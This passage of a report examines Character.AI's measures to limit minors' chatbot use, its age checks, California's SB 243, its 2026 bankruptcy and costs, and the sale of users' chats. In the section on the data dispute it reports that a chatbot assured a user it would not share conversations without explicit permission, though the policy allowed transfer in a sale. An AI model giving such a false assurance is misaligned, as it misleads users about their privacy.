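| Date | Measure | Trigger | What happens | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crisis pop-up | The user types certain phrases about self-harm or suicide | A message points to a suicide prevention helpline | None |
| October 2024 | One-hour notice | A session reaches one hour | A message tells the user how long they have spent | None |
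| December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers | The account belongs to someone under 18 | Characters give more cautious replies | None |
| March 2025 | Parents' activity report | The teenager enters a parent's email address | The parent gets a weekly summary of time spent and favourite characters | None |
| October 2025 | Daily cap | The company classes the user as under 18 | Open-ended chat stops for the day | Two hours at first, then less |
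| Late November 2025 | Ban | The same | Open-ended chat is no longer available | No open-ended chat at all |

The one-hour notice depends on the length of a session, so people who make frequent short visits may not see it. Someone who made four visits of 29 minutes, the average length Tech Newsday gave in 2023, would spend nearly two hours on the site without seeing the notice. The crisis pop-up depends on what a user types, regardless of how long they have been chatting. *60 Minutes* reporters who tested it in December 2025 could close it and keep chatting.

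The model for teenagers changed what characters wrote, especially about romance, and the company added filters for messages from both users and characters. The change addressed part of Garcia's complaint. It may also have shortened some conversations, if romance kept some teenagers chatting, but the company appears to have published no comparison of conversation lengths.

The parents' report showed parents how much time their child spent on Character.AI each day. It did not include the conversations, and parents received it only if their child set it up. A child could also keep some use out of the report by opening a second account, as Garcia says her son did.

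The October 2025 cap was the first measure that stopped anyone from chatting. At two hours a day, it would have affected mainly heavier users, since daily users of all ages averaged 70 to 80 minutes at about that time. The company then lowered the cap to zero. Its deadline for doing so was 25 November, though some accounts give the 24th. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company describing these steps as in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

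Colin Adams, chief executive at the time of the bankruptcy, later told the court that the restrictions took several months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). A company statement from January 2026 mentioned only users in the United States, so the ban may have reached other countries later.

### Age assurance and Stories

When Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, it also introduced age assurance, so it no longer relied only on the birth dates users entered. Its software estimates a user's age from signs such as which characters they talk to and how they chat. Users classed as minors lose open-ended chat. Adults wrongly classed as minors can regain access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification firm.

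Software that estimates users' ages can mistake adults for children and children for adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Character.AI does not appear to have published its error rates.

An age estimate based on behaviour also has little data to draw on when an account is new. The *60 Minutes* reporters found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reported that Kentucky made the same criticism a month later. A quick test like the reporters' can show that a false birth date gets a child in, but not how long the child could keep chatting before the software detected that they were a minor.

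The company replied to Kentucky that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for minors, and said it was disappointed that the state had sued after months of talks. But the strictness of the rule doesn't address Kentucky's criticism that children could easily get around it.

Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with Stories. A user picks characters, a genre and a premise, and the software writes a story that pauses for the user to choose what happens next. This leaves less room for a private relationship with one character, because the user mostly picks from options instead of writing freely. Kentucky alleged that minors could set up stories involving explicit relationships and violence. A child could also spend as long on Stories as on chatting.

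There appears to be no public data on how much time minors spent on Character.AI before and after the ban. Such data could mislead if it relied on declared ages. If a 15-year-old responded to the ban by opening an account with an adult's birth date, minors' recorded use would fall while their real use stayed the same.

### California's rule on breaks

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the company announced its ban. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. If a chatbot's operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

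Character.AI's one-hour notice already came sooner than the three-hour reminder required by SB 243. A three-hour reminder would rarely reach someone whose visits last half an hour, however many visits they make in a day. SB 243 also doesn't require operators to bar minors from open-ended chat, so the company's ban went further than California law. The reminder is required only when the operator knows the user's age, so a minor who successfully gives a false birth date can avoid both the reminder and the ban.

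### The newest user figures

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or is sold. The next day, Adams wrote in a sworn declaration that the service had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, although use "varies widely".

Adams repeated the two-hour average from 2023, this time under oath. He did not explain how the company had calculated it, and Rijo notes that Adams did not make clear whether it dated from before or after the ban on minors' chats. It is well above the 70 to 80 minutes that the company gave in November 2025. The average could have risen because lighter users left, or the company may have reused an old number. Adams worked for the company's proposed financial adviser and had replaced the previous chief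 executive, so he may have relied on figures that others had prepared.

The Justice Department's bankruptcy office gave the same two numbers in a court filing later that month, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The office probably took them from the company, so the filing does not independently confirm them.

Twelve million is eight million fewer than the 20 million monthly users that business publications reported in 2025. The ban probably explains only part of the difference. Minors made up about a tenth of US accounts by declared age. If they made up the same share of the 20 million monthly users and all of them left, the total would fall by about two million.

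### Why long use was expensive

Long use had helped the company attract investors in 2023, but it also raised costs, because the language model has to run on expensive chips for every reply. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however much they chat, and free users pay nothing.

The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report on the declaration. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, a total that PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also reports, or about $7 million a month. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, less than the company was spending on computing alone.

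The daily figures from November 2025 imply about 13.5 billion minutes of use a month, or 225 million hours. At a computing cost of $10 million a month, an hour of chatting cost the company roughly 4.4 cents. At that rate, a person who chatted for 80 minutes every day cost about $1.80 a month, and one who chatted for two hours every day cost about $2.70. The true cost of serving chats was probably lower, because some of the computing may have gone into training models.

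A $9.99 subscription would easily cover either amount, but few people subscribed. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, which at $9.99 each would mean about 280,000 subscribers, a little over 2% of the 12 million monthly users.

The company earned some money from free users through advertising, which it launched inside the app in mid-2025. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. Ads gave the company a more direct reason to want long visits, because people who stay longer can see more of them. Before that, extra hours from free users brought in no direct income, which weakens the simplest version of the claim that the company profited from long conversations. It does not weaken Garcia's suggestion that the company wanted those conversations as training data. Long use could also impress investors or lead some people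 to subscribe.

### The company's account of its failure

The company reduced its losses by renting cheaper chips, adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, and cutting staff. In August 2026 it was still losing about $8 million to $9 million a month. Many employees had left because they doubted it would survive, according to Bot Mutiny.

In its court papers, the company blamed high costs together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures support this, since revenue didn't cover the computing bill, let alone the $19.7 million the company spent on salaries and benefits from January to August. The lawsuits could still have hastened the bankruptcy,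 because a company that loses money every month depends on new investment, and Rijo writes that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away.

### The dispute over users' chats

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would keep the service running while it looked for a buyer, but would close it if no suitable bid arrived. The assets for sale included users' private conversations. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that none of these conditions appeared in the standard sale contract the company prepared for bidders.

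The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on whether a sale would break promises to users. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July, while already trying to sell its assets. A chatbot had told a user who asked that it would not share their conversations "without your explicit permission", although the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information in a sale. The court ordered the appointment, and Lucy Thomson became ombudsman on 18 November.

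By then the company had chosen an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the firm was registered in Delaware only the day before it was chosen. Its backer later turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or resell the data.

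The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law bars the sale of sensitive chats and of any chats that users wrote as minors. The data also included internet addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general wanted the court to exclude sensitive material, and models trained on it, from the sale. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require.

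The company had a practical reason to include the chats, because users who stayed would otherwise lose their histories with their characters, which are much of what makes a companion chatbot worth returning to. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that the company should at least ask users to opt in before it transferred their data. People could then keep their chats without the company transferring those of everyone who had stopped using the service.

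### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The bid for the platform was about 3% of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023 and would cover roughly four months of losses at the August rate.

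The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets part of the states' demand but may leave gaps. Someone who chatted at 15 in 2023 will have turned 18 by the end of 2026, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the buyer will receive the chats they had as a minor. The buyer could also receive minors' accounts with false adult birth dates if the age checks missed them.

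The buyer will also get the AI models. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that deleting minors' chats might not remove what models had learned from them. It cites a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data it had improperly collected from children. It is unproven whether Character.AI's models contain such data, but Kentucky alleges that the company used children's disclosures to improve them.

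The sale still needs the court's approval, and Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December 2026. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors. SB 243 would not require the new owner to keep the ban, so the owner could let minors open accounts and chat freely again unless the court or another law prevents it.
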